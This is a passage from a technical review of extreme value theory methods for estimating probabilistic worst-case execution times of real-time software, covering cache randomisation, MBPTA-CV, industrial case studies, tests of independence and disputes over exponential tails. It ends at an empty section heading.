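The independent answer came from static probabilistic timing analysis, which starts from the possible times of each instruction and their probabilities. Suppose each of two instructions takes 1 cycle with probability 0.9 and 100 cycles with probability 0.1. Together they take 2 cycles with probability 0.81, 101 cycles with probability 0.18 and 200 cycles with probability 0.01. Repeating this calculation for every instruction gives the distribution for the whole program, including times with probabilities as small as 10⁻¹⁶.

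The calculation is too difficult for most real processors, and even here it required simplifications. For this comparison, the team left out the data cache and kept only the instruction cache. Finding the exact chance of a cache hit would also have taken too much computation, so they used a lower bound. The reference distribution is therefore cautious, with times somewhat longer than the true ones.

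The team tested eight programs from EEMBC Autobench, a benchmark suite modelled on automotive software. The procedure stopped after 300 to 650 runs, averaging 425. For every program, the fitted pWCET was higher than the calculated one, by 2% to 9% at an exceedance probability of 10⁻¹³ and by 3% to 15% at 10⁻¹⁶. Using 10,000 runs changed the estimates at 10⁻¹³ by less than 3%. The team treats 10⁻¹³ as roughly the level that the strictest avionics rules require, but its assumptions of 100 runs a second and 10⁻⁹ failures an hour give about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is still within the range tested.

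The agreement is probably due to how running times arise on this processor. Each is the sum of many small, nearly independent delays, so the distribution should be close to normal. As with the normal scores above, an exponential curve then overestimates the tail by a margin that grows further out, which matches the results.

These percentages understate the error in failure rates, however, because they compare running times, and a small difference in time can be a large difference in probability. Suppose that running times are normally distributed with a mean of 100 microseconds and a standard deviation of 2. A run exceeds 114.7 microseconds with probability 10⁻¹³, but would exceed a limit 2% lower nearly 3,000 times as often. The errors in the 2012 experiment were all on the safe side, but an AI developer would need to know the probability of exceeding a fixed limit, which is harder to estimate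 accurately.

The experiment also cannot show that a real processor behaves like the simulated one. The simulator and the calculation use the same description of the cache. If both omitted some source of delay, their answers could agree and still be wrong.

### A comparison of probabilities

In *Study of the Reliability of Statistical Timing Analysis for Real-Time Systems* (2015), Maxim, Soboczenski and colleagues studied response time, which includes the time a program spends waiting while more urgent programs use the processor. They generated 100 sets of five programs, simulated 10,000 response times for the least urgent program in each set, and fitted several curves to those times. They then compared each curve's probability of a missed deadline with the exactly calculated value.

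The Gumbel fit gave too low a probability in 11 of the 100 cases. In the worst of these, it gave 0.0029 when the true value was 0.0050. The authors consider such errors small enough to accept. That is reasonable for an estimate, but a bound that is too low in 11% of cases would fail even the ordinary 95% standard. The fit could also be far too high. In one case it gave 3 × 10⁻²³ when the true probability was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷³, but this error is harmless in practice because both numbers are far below any safety limit.

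A more elaborate procedure based on block maxima never underestimated the probabilities, but it was much more pessimistic. The normal distribution did worst, with some probabilities too low by as many as 50 orders of magnitude, even though they almost matched the true ones on an ordinary graph. A curve that matches the bulk of the data can be useless in the tail, as Butler and Finelli had warned.

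### Cache layouts that the tests miss

A weakness of a random cache is that several addresses can occasionally land in the same set. In Milutinovic and colleagues' example, this happens to five addresses about once in a million runs. Their example belongs to a line of work that began in 2014 with *Heart of Gold*, in which Abella, Quiñones and colleagues asked which unseen events EVT can account for.

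Extreme value statistics can account for new combinations of events that occurred separately in the tests. Suppose that a program makes 1,000 memory accesses, each with a 1% chance of a miss. In 500 runs, at least one access will almost certainly never miss. This does no harm, because the other accesses miss often and each miss adds the same delay, so the sample shows how misses add up. The method fails when an event that never occurs in the sample adds far more time than any event that does.

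One of their examples is a short program that adds two lists of numbers, on a processor with a 256-slot cache and random replacement. A miss costs about 1,000 cycles. The program needs two blocks of data, and loading the second pushes out the first with probability 1/256. In the other 255 cases out of 256, the program has exactly two misses and takes between 2,094 and 2,098 cycles. A third miss raises the time to as much as 3,100 cycles. The chance that 300 runs include no third miss is

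(255/256)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.31

In that case the data still pass the i.i.d. tests and the fit converges, but the curve describes a variation of four cycles and the resulting bound is far too low.

The number of runs needed follows from the same reasoning as the rule of three, with a stricter standard than 5%. Abella and colleagues require the chance that N runs all miss an event of probability P to be below 10⁻⁹. Since ln 10⁹ is about 20.7, the requirement is roughly

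N ≥ 20.7/P

For P = 1/256, the engineer needs about 5,300 runs, and for a layout that occurs once in a million runs, about 21 million. 300 runs are enough only for events with a probability of at least 0.067, and 1,000 runs only for those with a probability above 0.02. If the required exceedance probability is 10⁻¹⁵, events across a very wide range of probabilities are common enough to matter but too rare for a few hundred runs to catch reliably.

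Running a program millions of times is usually impractical, so the paper proposes testing it on a smaller cache. In a cache with random placement, dividing the number of sets by F multiplies the chance that M particular addresses all share a set by F^(M−1). In Milutinovic and colleagues' example, cutting the cache from 32 sets to 2 would raise the probability of the bad layout from about one in a million to one in 16. The engineer then compares the average time on the small cache with the time the original fitted curve gives at the bad layout's original probability. If the average is higher, the curve is suspect.

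The team tried this on a program they had written as a hard case, in which two heavily used blocks of data rarely share a set. The fitted curve gave 189,374 cycles at the relevant probability. The average time was 186,168 cycles on the full cache but 192,430 on a cache half the size, which exceeded the fitted value and showed that it was too low. Eleven EEMBC programs didn't need the test on a smaller cache, because crowded layouts occurred in more than half of their runs. The team nevertheless report that, for every cache design they examined, they could write a program that defeats ordinary MBPTA.

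The remedy depends on knowing P before the event occurs. Engineers can calculate P from the cache design and the addresses the program uses, but could not have inferred it from the running times. An AI tester has no comparable information from which to calculate how often an undiscovered kind of harmful query will occur.

### When the sample holds only a few slow runs

Even when slow layouts appear in the tests, there may be too few for a good fit. *Measurement-Based Worst-Case Execution Time Estimation Using the Coefficient of Variation* (Abella, Padilla and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a benchmark called cacheb. Of 1,000 runs, 959 took between 879,000 and 1,125,000 cycles, and the other 41 took between 1,402,000 and 2,152,000. Fitting the top 100 values mixes the slow group with ordinary runs and gives a shape of 0.416, a very heavy tail. With 10,000 runs, the top 100 all come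 from the slow group and the fitted shape is −0.028, an almost exactly exponential tail.

Their method, MBPTA-CV, detects such mixtures through the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For excesses that follow a GPD with a shape ξ below 0.5, it equals

1/√(1 − 2ξ)

The coefficient of variation is 1 for an exponential tail, more than 1 for a heavy tail and less than 1 for a tail with an upper limit. The analyst discards the lower half of the running times and calculates the coefficient for the excesses over each possible threshold. A threshold is acceptable if it leaves at least 50 excesses and the tail is not significantly heavy at that threshold or at any higher one that leaves at least ten excesses. The analyst chooses the acceptable threshold whose coefficient is closest to 1 and fits an exponential curve with the same mean excess. If no threshold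 is acceptable, the analyst collects more runs.

The last rule means the method never reports a heavy tail. Abella and colleagues justify this by noting that a program in a critical system has a finite maximum running time. They therefore treat a sample that looks heavy-tailed as a sign of too few runs. *The Misconception of Exponential Tail Upper-Bounding in Probabilistic Real-Time* (Reghenzani, Massari and Fornaciari, 2018) disputes the idea that an exponential tail is always an upper bound.

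On 16 EEMBC programs, MBPTA-CV needed 1,063 runs on average, compared with 1,644 for the 2012 procedure. At an exceedance probability of 10⁻¹⁵, the two gave broadly similar results for 14 programs. For the other two, cacheb and matrix, the 2012 procedure's estimates were about a third of MBPTA-CV's. It had stopped with blocks so large that only seven maxima were left to fit. With 10,000 runs, its estimates rose to 100% and 95% of MBPTA-CV's. The earlier curves had already stopped changing from round to round, so convergence did not show that they were right.

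The team also checked the estimates directly by running two of the programs ten million times each on the simulator, which took about ten days with 500 jobs in parallel. MBPTA-CV had produced its estimates from 500 runs of one program and 2,000 of the other. At an exceedance probability of 10⁻⁷, the estimates were 1.1% and 25.8% above the observed times. This is good evidence for extrapolating over about four orders of magnitude, although the observed value at 10⁻⁷ rests on roughly one run. The target of 10⁻¹⁵ is eight orders of magnitude smaller. The researchers had already confirmed that their samples included every important kind of cache layout, so the check did not test what happens when one is missing.

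### Programs with more than one path

Randomising the cache does not account for a program's inputs, which in most programs determine the path a run takes through the code. Cucu-Grosjean and colleagues require enough runs of every path and state that the result holds only for the paths tested. They tried the method on an artificial program whose slowest path they knew. Every mixture of runs that included this path gave an estimate above the calculated distribution, and the proportion of slow-path runs made little difference. They also included an estimate from 10,000 runs that never took the slowest path, to illustrate that such an estimate supports no claim about that path.

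They then compared two estimates for each of seven standard benchmark programs, one from all tested paths and one from the slowest path alone. The two differed by at most 11%, which shows that mixing paths does little harm. Because both estimates came from EVT, their agreement does not show that either is correct.

Testing every path is rarely feasible because the number of paths multiplies with each branch and loop. Engineers also cannot assume users will take each path as often as the tests do. One solution is to fit a separate curve to each relevant path and, at each probability, use whichever curve is highest. Another is to measure a modified program that is at least as slow as any path of the original.

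A third, called Extended Path Coverage and described by Mezzetti, Fernandez and colleagues in *EPC Enacted* (2017), constructs running times for untested paths. Engineers divide the program into basic blocks, which are stretches of code without branches, and measure each block at least once on some path. A block may have run quickly because the code before it had already loaded the data it needed. To cancel this advantage, the method adds the delay of a cache miss to the measured times at random, with a probability calculated for each memory access. Calculating these probabilities requires the addresses that each block uses and the random layout of the cache in each run. The method then joins the padded block times into artificial measurements of the untested paths and passes them to EVT with the real ones. Mezzetti and colleagues built the method into a commercial timing tool and applied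 it to a railway program on a physical processor with randomised caches.

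## Execution-time measurements on real hardware and industrial programs

Nobody can calculate the true distribution of running times for most physical processors, so researchers check a fitted curve against a longer series of measurements. This check can reveal that the curve is too low within the range of those measurements, but engineers want to use the curve at probabilities much smaller than the check covers.

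### Avionics, space and rail programs

Two European research projects, PROARTIS and PROXIMA, developed much of MBPTA and tried it on industrial software. *Measurement-Based Probabilistic Timing Analysis* (Wartel, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2013) applied it to an Airbus program that gathers data from an aircraft's flight control computers. In service, the program runs on an MPC755 processor, whose caches had made a conventional analysis impractical. This processor lacks the random caches that MBPTA requires, so the team ran the program on a simulator of a modified processor, with an operating system designed to add no timing variation.

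The team analysed three of the program's functions and the operating system's switch from one program to the next. They followed Cucu-Grosjean and colleagues' 2012 procedure, taking the maximum of each block of 50 runs, so even 500 runs supply only ten maxima. All four sets of times passed the tests for i.i.d. data, but two passed narrowly, with p-values for independence of 0.07 and 0.08, just above the usual rejection threshold of 0.05.

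Wartel and colleagues call the resulting bounds "sound by construction" and much tighter than those the program's owners had been using. Tighter bounds save processor capacity, but tightness is not evidence that they are high enough. The argument for soundness depends on the design of the simulated caches, so the study is stronger evidence that MBPTA can handle a large avionics program than that its bounds hold on real hardware.

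Later studies used setups closer to existing hardware. Baldovin, Mezzetti and Vardanega (2015), in *Timing Analysis of an Avionics Case Study on Complex Hardware/Software Platforms*, considered single-core processors with randomisation in software and multicore processors with modified hardware. Cros, Kosmidis and colleagues, in *Dynamic Software Randomisation*, applied software randomisation to an aerospace program. PROXIMA's own review, *D3.10 Lessons learned from industrial case studies* (2016), also covers a satellite program that adjusts the mirrors of a space telescope and a rail program that can trigger a train's emergency brakes.

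The most informative result came from the rail study, in which engineers ran the program on a LEON3 processor with random caches, built on a reconfigurable chip. They chose ten sets of inputs, each of which sends the program down a different path, and planned at least 1,000 runs of each. In *On uses of Extreme Value Theory fit for industrial-quality WCET analysis*, Milutinovic, Mezzetti and colleagues (2017) compared curves for single paths with curves for the pooled times of two paths. The pooled curve for one pair was lower than the curve of either path alone, and therefore unsafe, while the pooled curve for another pair was far higher than both.

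Mixing paths did little harm in the 2012 simulator experiments, but the rail result shows that it can. Times from two paths follow different distributions, so a slope fitted to the pooled times partly reflects how the paths overlap. For example, if one path is always slower than the other, the gap between them can look like a long tail. Milutinovic and colleagues therefore recommend fitting each path separately, which requires the engineer to know which paths exist.

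### Programs that fit badly

In 2016, Lima, Dias and Barros published a critical assessment, *Extreme Value Theory for Estimating Task Execution Time Bounds: A Careful Look*. According to Milutinovic and colleagues, who dispute its conclusions, they found that some programs' execution times varied enough for EVT, but no extreme value curve fitted them well. They could not apply EVT to programs that took nearly the same time on every run. They also found that the Gumbel distribution was not always a reliable model, and pointed out that randomising the cache does nothing about variation from other sources, such as floating-point arithmetic or the path a program takes.

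When a program's execution times are nearly constant, most of its maxima are tied and give no information about a smooth tail. Milutinovic and colleagues reply that such a program needs no extrapolation, because the longest measured time is a reasonable estimate of the worst case if the tests are representative. They respond to the poor fits by saying that Lima and colleagues included programs with no fixed limit on their inputs, so those programs have no finite worst case. They agree that every source of variation needs separate treatment.

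To defend the Gumbel approach, they analysed aifftr, a signal-processing benchmark, on a platform that meets MBPTA's requirements. They ran it 1,000 times and fitted several curves. The fitted shape was 0.086 with the 40 highest times, which indicates a slightly heavy tail, and −0.55 with the 15 highest, which indicates a tail with an upper limit close to the data. Neither estimate is reliable, because the standard error of the shape is about 0.17 with 40 excesses, and 15 excesses are fewer than the minimum of 20 that Belzile and Davison advise.

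The choice of curve greatly affected the bound. At an exceedance probability of 10⁻¹⁵, an exponential curve fitted to the 40 highest times gave a bound of about 5.6 million cycles. A general curve fitted to the 95 highest times gave more than 23 million, although those 95 times were compatible with an exponential tail in a statistical test. When the team extended the measurements to five million runs, the exponential curve stayed just above the observed times.

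This is good evidence for the exponential curve down to probabilities of about one in a million, but much weaker evidence at 10⁻¹⁵, because curves that are fairly close within the measured range can separate widely beyond it. For example, if an exponential curve and one with a shape parameter of 0.086 are both fitted to the top 4% of times and have the same mean excess, the second lies about 1.5 times as far above the threshold as the first at a probability of one in a million, and 4.7 times as far at 10⁻¹⁵.

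Silva, Arcaro and Silva De Oliveira (2017), in *On Using GEV or Gumbel Models When Applying EVT for Probabilistic WCET*, fitted both the Gumbel and the general GEV distribution to samples of increasing size, from real programs and from artificial data. They then compared the estimates and their confidence intervals with the largest values in samples of up to 100 million.

A comparison of this kind needs care, because the largest of n runs is itself a matter of chance. Suppose that an analyst knows the exact time that a run exceeds with probability 1/n. The chance that at least one of n new runs exceeds it is

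1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 0.63

An exactly correct estimate at that probability will therefore look too low in 63% of comparisons. If the true exceedance probability is twice what the analyst thinks, all n runs will still stay below the estimate 14% of the time. A single comparison with the longest observed run can therefore detect a large error but cannot confirm the stated probability precisely. Comparisons across many programs, or at an execution time that the long series exceeds dozens of times, give a stronger test.

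### Computers without special hardware

Most computers have no random caches, and their programs face interference from the operating system and from other programs running at the same time. Vasconcelos, Lima and colleagues (2023), in *On vulnerabilities in EVT-based timing analysis*, tested MBPTA in these conditions on a Raspberry Pi 3B, a cheap four-core computer. They judged EVT effective overall, but it did not always produce an adequate model or coherent pWCET estimates. They regard this as a risk because engineers use MBPTA mainly on such platforms, where classical methods do not work.

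In *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory*, Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan (2024) made forecasts from runs on an ordinary Intel server and checked them against later runs. Their introductory example is a simulated social network that applies filters to users' photographs. They fitted a curve to the first 419 of 4,419 response times and, for each horizon, forecast the response time that later requests should exceed once, on average. A fit to the full set gave a shape parameter of 0.0, with a standard error of 0.1.

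| Later requests | Forecast (seconds) | 95% interval | Longest observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16.0 | 15.4 to 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 1,000 | 16.3 | 15.5 to 17.0 | 16.7 |
| 2,000 | 16.5 | 15.4 to 17.7 | 16.8 |
| 4,000 | 16.9 | 15.4 to 18.4 | 17.2 |

All four forecasts were lower than the longest time observed, and all four intervals included it. The horizons overlap, so the four results are far from independent, and even a correct curve would forecast too low more than half the time. An engineer who needs a safe limit should therefore use the upper end of the interval, which at 4,000 requests is 1.5 seconds above the forecast. That margin is large compared with the 0.9 seconds by which the forecast rose between 500 and 4,000 requests.

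On real machine-learning programs, EVT accurately predicted the longest execution time, by the study's criterion, in 57% of cases for training algorithms and 75% of cases for trained neural networks that control machines. The way inputs were generated may explain part of the difference. Inputs for the training algorithms came from a tool that searches for slow cases, and such inputs are unlikely to be independent draws from one unchanging distribution.

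### A radar system with short tails

*Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates people's body positions from radar signals, for uses such as detecting falls in a bathroom. It runs on a Raspberry Pi 5 and has five operating profiles, which trade accuracy for speed. Each profile limits the part of the radar signal the program examines and the number of people it processes, so the work per frame has a known maximum.

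The team first set a time limit for each profile by multiplying the maximum amounts of work by measured times per operation, using the 99.9th percentile from deliberately demanding tests plus 5%. They then ran 10,000 frames per profile, fitted a GPD to the slowest 5% of the times, and calculated the time that one frame in a million should exceed. All times in the table are in milliseconds.

| Profile | Slowest measured frame | Limit from the simple rule | EVT level at one in a million | Deadline |
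|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Light | 11.9 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 14 |
| Light | 20.1 | 22.4 | 23.1 | 23 |
| Balanced | 30.8 | 33.6 | 34.4 | 35 |
| Precise | 41.4 | 44.2 | 45.3 | 45 |
| Ultra-Precise | 51.8 | 54.8 | 56.1 | 55 |

The fitted shapes ranged from −0.12 to −0.08, so every fitted tail had an upper limit, as one would expect of a program with a fixed maximum workload running alone on one core at a constant clock speed. These upper limits also explain why the EVT levels were only 0.4 to 1.3 milliseconds above the simple limits. A tail's upper limit can still be well beyond the data, though. With a shape of −0.08, the upper limit is 12.5 times the scale above the threshold, while the one-in-a-million level is only about 7 times the scale above it.

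Those small differences mattered because four of the five EVT levels exceeded the deadlines. Zheng and colleagues had seen no missed deadlines in their 10,000-frame tests, but after this comparison they described their limits as probabilistic and suggested raising the margin from 5% to about 8%. EVT was useful here because counting missed deadlines had given no reason to doubt the limit. At the system's standard rate of 20 frames a second, a probability of one in a million per frame is about one overrun every 14 hours.

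The standard error of each shape is about 0.04 if the 500 excesses are independent. It may be larger, because neighbouring frames of a recording usually contain the same people in similar positions. The one-in-a-million levels were not checked against a longer run. Their agreement with the simple rule is not an independent check, because both sets of figures come from measurements of the same program on the same computer.

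In a further experiment, the team ran demanding memory and cache tests on the other three cores while the radar program used the Precise profile. The program's slowest frame took 46.8 milliseconds, longer than the EVT level of 45.3, and 2.1% of frames missed the 45-millisecond deadline. The EVT level came from measurements of the program running alone, so it did not account for competition for memory. Zheng and colleagues advise engineers to recalibrate the margin under the expected load or to reserve processor and memory capacity for the program.

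### A scan matcher whose fits failed

Takano (2026) reached the opposite result for self-driving software. *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher* examines the part of the Autoware driving system that locates a vehicle by aligning laser scans with a map. Each alignment should finish within 100 milliseconds. Takano timed the existing C++ version and a new Rust version on an AMD processor with one core reserved for the test.

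For each of ten test inputs, Takano timed each version 1,000 times in each of three sessions, restarting the computer between sessions. Takano then fitted a GPD to the slowest 5% of times in each of 18 of these series. Each fit used only 50 excesses, so the standard error of a shape near zero would be about 0.14 even with independent data. Some fitted shapes were extreme, with absolute values as high as 1.28.

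Takano decided in advance to extrapolate only if the run times were independent and the fitted curve matched the data. Neither condition held. The correlation between a run's time and the times of the ten runs before it reached 0.74, whereas independent runs would give about 0.03. One of the 18 curves also missed the observed 99.9th percentile by more than three times the width of the observed tail. Takano therefore rejected the tail models and reported only the longest measured times, 988 milliseconds for C++ and 611 milliseconds for Rust.

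A Gumbel curve fitted to the pooled times had seemed reasonable because its estimate was only 6.5% above the longest observed time. Takano uses it to illustrate that a plausible result cannot make up for a failed assumption.

The dependence probably arose because each session repeated the same input on a computer that kept its state between runs, without the resets that MBPTA uses. Even if the runs had been independent, a curve fitted to repeated runs of one input would describe only the 1% variation caused by the machine and leave out the much larger variation caused by the scans. On the slowest input, the C++ version had a median time of 978 milliseconds and a maximum of 988, while the Rust version had a median of only 7.7 milliseconds on its fastest input.

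Takano dealt with the inputs by studying the algorithm. In the Rust version, each alignment handles at most 2,000 points, compares each with at most 64 nearby map cells, and makes at most 31 passes. That limits the main calculation to 3,968,000 repetitions, and one of the constructed inputs reaches this number exactly. The limit covers inputs that no test drive has produced, but it applies to the amount of work rather than the time taken, and Takano does not claim a certified time bound.

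Data recorded on a drive through Istanbul show how far ordinary use can differ from such tests. Only 501 of the 22,416 recorded alignments involved real matching work, because the map covered a small part of the route. The C++ version took more than 100 milliseconds in 284 of those 501, a failure rate high enough to estimate by counting. The Rust version had no overruns and a maximum of 57 milliseconds. Even if the 501 alignments were independent, the rule of three would only bound its overrun rate at 0.6%.

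### Certification

None of these industrial studies names a certified product that relies on a pWCET from EVT. The strongest statement is PROXIMA's report of "positive feedback from the certification authorities". Positive feedback on a research method is much weaker than approval of a product whose safety case depends on it.

The same review reports that engineers at the time tested the Airbus program by measuring its running times on a few inputs that they judged to be the worst operational cases. The industrial partner in rail used no formal timing analysis because its clients did not require one. The review also identifies a practical obstacle to MBPTA, whose tools insert measuring code into the program. Certification authorities are usually reluctant to allow code in the final version that serves no functional requirement.

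Milutinovic and colleagues consider the method fit for industrial use, but they acknowledged in 2017 that successful case studies had not fully removed industry's doubts about the quality of the bounds. In their view, measurements can support certification of the most critical software only if the engineer can prove control over every condition that significantly affects the running time, a proof that an accurate curve fit does not supply.

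### From one in a million to one in a billion

Even the longest of these measurement series are far too short to verify the probabilities that safety rules require. Suppose an engineer claims a program will exceed its time limit once in a billion runs, and then observes five million runs without an overrun. If the claim is correct, the expected number of overruns in the test is 0.005. If the true rate is a hundred times higher, the expected number is only 0.5, and the test has a 61% chance of showing none. By the rule of three, the test gives a 95% upper bound on the overrun rate of 6 in 10 million, which is 600 times the claimed rate.

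The same calculation applies however well the curve fits the five million measured times. A close fit confirms the curve only where there are data. There could still be a rare mode that the measurements missed, or a slight bend in the tail that has little effect at a probability of one in a million and a large effect at one in a billion.

Directly testing a claim of at most one overrun per billion runs would take three billion runs without an overrun. For a program that takes 10 milliseconds, that is nearly a year of continuous running on one processor, which is slow but possible. For a claim of 10⁻¹⁵, the same test would take almost a million years. Silva and colleagues' samples of 100 million runs are larger than most, but even if none of those runs overran, the upper bound on the overrun probability would be 3 in 100 million, thirty times too high to support a claim of one in a billion.

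## Arguments over when an execution-time fit is safe

No series of measurements is long enough to check a pWCET at one in a billion, so engineers have to rely partly on argument to show that it is safe. Critics have questioned the choice of curve, the tests engineers run on their data, how closely testing resembles operation, and the definition of the pWCET itself.

### Whether an exponential tail is always high enough

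Engineers often fit an exponential tail to running times even when the data suggest a shorter one. They reason that a real-time program always finishes, so its running time has a maximum and the true shape parameter should be negative. An exponential curve has no upper limit and lies above every curve with a negative shape and the same scale, so it should overestimate the chance of a long running time. *Probabilistic Worst-Case Timing Analysis* (Cazorla, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, reports that the designers of MBPTA-CV also justify the exponential fit by citing the randomised platforms on which they use the method and their practice of fitting each path separately.

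Reghenzani and colleagues object that the scale does not stay the same. An engineer who settles on an exponential curve before fitting it will choose the scale that best matches the data, and that scale is smaller than the true one. In their counterexample, the mean excess is 100. A GPD has a mean excess of σ/(1 − ξ), so if the true shape is −0.4, the true scale is 140 and no excess can be larger than 140/0.4 = 350. An exponential curve with the same mean has a scale of 100. The two probabilities of an excess larger than x are

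true tail: (1 − x/350)^2.5

exponential tail: e^(−x/100)

| Excess | True probability of a larger one | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.680 | 0.607 |
| 100 | 0.431 | 0.368 |
| 179 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 300 | 0.008 | 0.050 |
| 350 | 0 | 0.030 |

The exponential curve is below the true one until they cross at an excess of 179, so it is not an upper bound everywhere. But this error is in the part of the tail with the most data. About one excess in six is larger than 179, and an engineer can count those directly. At the tiny probabilities for which engineers use EVT, the exponential curve is far above the true one.

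Reghenzani and colleagues still consider the method unsafe, because the crossing point depends on the unknown shape and, they argue, moves towards infinity as the shape approaches zero. That last step appears to be a mistake. If x is the excess divided by the mean excess, then for shapes close to zero the logarithm of the true probability is approximately

−x + ξ(x²/2 − x)

The logarithm of the exponential probability is −x, so the curves cross at x = 2 no matter how small ξ is. In the example, the crossing point approaches 200, and more than 13% of excesses are larger than that.

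The order of the steps also matters. If the engineer first fits all the parameters and only then sets a negative shape to zero, the scale stays at 140 and the exponential curve is above the fitted one everywhere. According to Cazorla and colleagues, the 2012 procedure works in this order, while MBPTA-CV fits the best exponential curve directly. The extra safety makes the bound much looser. The level that one excess in a billion should pass is 2,072 with a scale of 100 and 2,901 with a scale of 140, although the true maximum excess is 350.

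A more serious weakness of the argument from a finite maximum is that a program can have a maximum running time and still have a tail that looks exponential, or heavy, over the range that matters. It can also have a rare slow mode that the sample misses, and then any curve fitted to the sample may be far too low. The defence of the exponential tail therefore depends mainly on the engineer understanding the platform's delays and fitting each path separately.

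### What statistical tests can establish

Before fitting a curve, engineers usually test whether their measurements look i.i.d. Reghenzani, Massari and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic-WCET Reliability*, measured how well such tests work. EVT can work with some dependence, so they checked three weaker conditions with one test each: KPSS for stationarity, BDS for dependence between runs close together, and R/S for dependence over long stretches.

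Each test rejects a sample that would be very unlikely if the test's condition held. At the usual 5% level, a test wrongly rejects 5% of sound samples, and with three independent tests, 14% of sound samples (1 − 0.95³) fail at least one. A wrong rejection only wastes measurements, but passing a sample that violates the condition is dangerous, and the 5% level does not limit how often that happens. The probability that a test catches a violation, called its power, depends on the kind and size of the violation and on the number of runs.

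The team generated 1,000 artificial series of 1,000 values from each of several sources. The table gives the percentage of series that each test rejected.

| Source of the values | KPSS | BDS | R/S | At least one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, normal | 6.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 13.9 |
| Independent, Poisson | 5.3 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 12.3 |
| Normal in the first half, Poisson in the second | 4.7 | 100 | 6.9 | 100 |
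| Each value depends on the previous two | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Long memory | 83.1 | 99.2 | 98 | 100 |
| Slow upward drift | 100 | 5.5 | 100 | 100 |

The three tests together caught every faulty series, but BDS alone missed almost all the drifting ones. The violations were large. The drift, for example, raised the mean by one standard deviation over the 1,000 values. Smaller violations are much harder to detect. With 1,000 runs, a standard test for correlation between neighbouring runs detects a correlation of 0.1 about 89% of the time, but one of 0.05 only about 35%. If half of all platforms had a correlation of 0.05 and the rest had none, about 41% of the platforms that passed the test would have correlated runs.

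The counts in the Poisson row are i.i.d. and passed the tests at the expected rate, so Reghenzani and colleagues class them as suitable for EVT. But the maxima of Poisson counts have no limiting distribution, so the theorems behind the fitted curve do not cover them. Passing tests of independence and stationarity therefore does not show that a sample meets EVT's other requirement, that a limit exists.

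The team also ran four benchmark programs on five real computers, recording 100 series of 1,000 runs for each combination. On a simple microcontroller without an operating system, between 8% and 23% of the series failed at least one of the three tests for three of the programs. On an Intel i7 processor running Linux, which the team calls completely unpredictable, the same three programs had failure rates of 34%, 78% and 81%. An engineer who recorded a single series of the first program on the Intel machine would have had a 66% chance of passing all three tests. For the program with the 78% failure rate, recording five independent series instead of one would raise the chance of at least one false pass from 22% to 71%.

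Reghenzani and colleagues warn against repeatedly collecting new samples until one passes. They recommend testing many series and comparing the share rejected with the share expected from sound data. A rejection also does not prove danger. The fourth program repeated one calculation on the same input, and 79% of its series failed even on the microcontroller, where the only variation came from errors in the measuring equipment.

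Tests of the fitted curve have low power to detect a heavy tail, which is where a mistake matters most. If the true shape is 0.2 and the sample has 50 excesses, the standard error of the fitted shape is about 0.17, so a test at the 5% level will detect that the tail is heavier than exponential only about 40% of the time. If the test misses it and the engineer keeps an exponential curve with the correct mean, the estimate of the level that one excess in a billion should pass will be a twelfth of the true value. MBPTA-CV runs this risk because it accepts samples of as few as 50 excesses unless they look significantly heavy-tailed.

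Researchers have not agreed on how to judge a pWCET estimate. Cazorla and colleagues observe that some judge its quality by the results of the i.i.d. tests, which assumes that sound inputs lead to a sound estimate. Jiménez Gil and colleagues add that different implementations of the same fitting method can give different pWCETs for the same program.

### Dependence between runs

According to Cazorla and colleagues' survey, Santinelli and colleagues found that dependence between measurements can make the pWCET too low. The survey also describes a more optimistic study by Melani and colleagues. They agree that leftover cache contents and scheduling create strong dependence, but they think engineers can allow for it with suitable tests. They also suggest that dependence matters less when the program's inputs vary at random.

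George Lima and Iain Bate proposed adding a random amount to each measured time. This padding breaks ties and reduces the correlation between runs. If the added amounts vary as much as the measured times, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring runs falls to 0.25. Jiménez Gil and colleagues, who include Lima and Bate, report that this kind of randomisation produced i.i.d. data more effectively than randomised processors did, both on benchmarks and in industrial case studies. Cazorla and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that padding always leads to a reliable pWCET. Padding doesn't change the program, which may still produce several slow runs in a row.

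### Whether testing resembles operation

Cazorla and colleagues divide the safety argument into two parts. The engineer must show that running times under test conditions are at least as long as those in operation, and that the fitted curve is an upper bound on those test times. EVT and all the tests described above concern only the second part.

No statistical test on a sample of execution times can establish that the sample represents the conditions a program will meet in operation. Two steering programs might behave identically in every condition the engineers test, while one of them slows down badly in an untested condition, such as after a tyre bursts. The measurements of both programs would have the same distribution, so any statistical test calculated from them would reject both equally often.

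The tyre example comes from Jiménez Gil and colleagues, who note that the longest paths through a program often deal with emergencies that would be dangerous to stage. Even a test rig that connects the real controller to a simulated car is not entirely realistic. Their open problems include how to generate representative inputs, recognise an unrepresentative sample and correct a pWCET for one. They speculate that an engineer could bias the fit towards the right tail, but the engineer would have to know what that tail was, and they know of no published method for doing this.

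The designers of MBPTA respond that engineers should control the causes of variation instead of trying to detect a mismatch afterwards. In their 2013 paper, Cazorla and colleagues give the engineer three options for each cause:

- Force it to a value at least as bad as any in operation, as the 2012 test mode does for division.
- Randomise it in the same way during tests and operation. This suits memory layout, which has far too many possibilities to try. Ten blocks of code and data in a cache with 32 sets can have 32⁹ different layouts, or about 35 trillion.
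- Supply test inputs with the same distribution as those in operation, which the paper calls "possible but exceedingly difficult".

The first two options require control over the system, so the response works best for processors designed with MBPTA in mind. According to the 2019 survey, researchers had not studied representativeness for unmodified commercial hardware.

The survey defends probabilistic methods by arguing that the alternative, static analysis, also depends on a model of the processor, and that engineers generally cannot quantify how accurate that model is. Designers of critical systems also expect some overruns and add watchdogs and backups to keep the system safe when one occurs, but these measures are not evidence about how often overruns happen.

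### What a pWCET means

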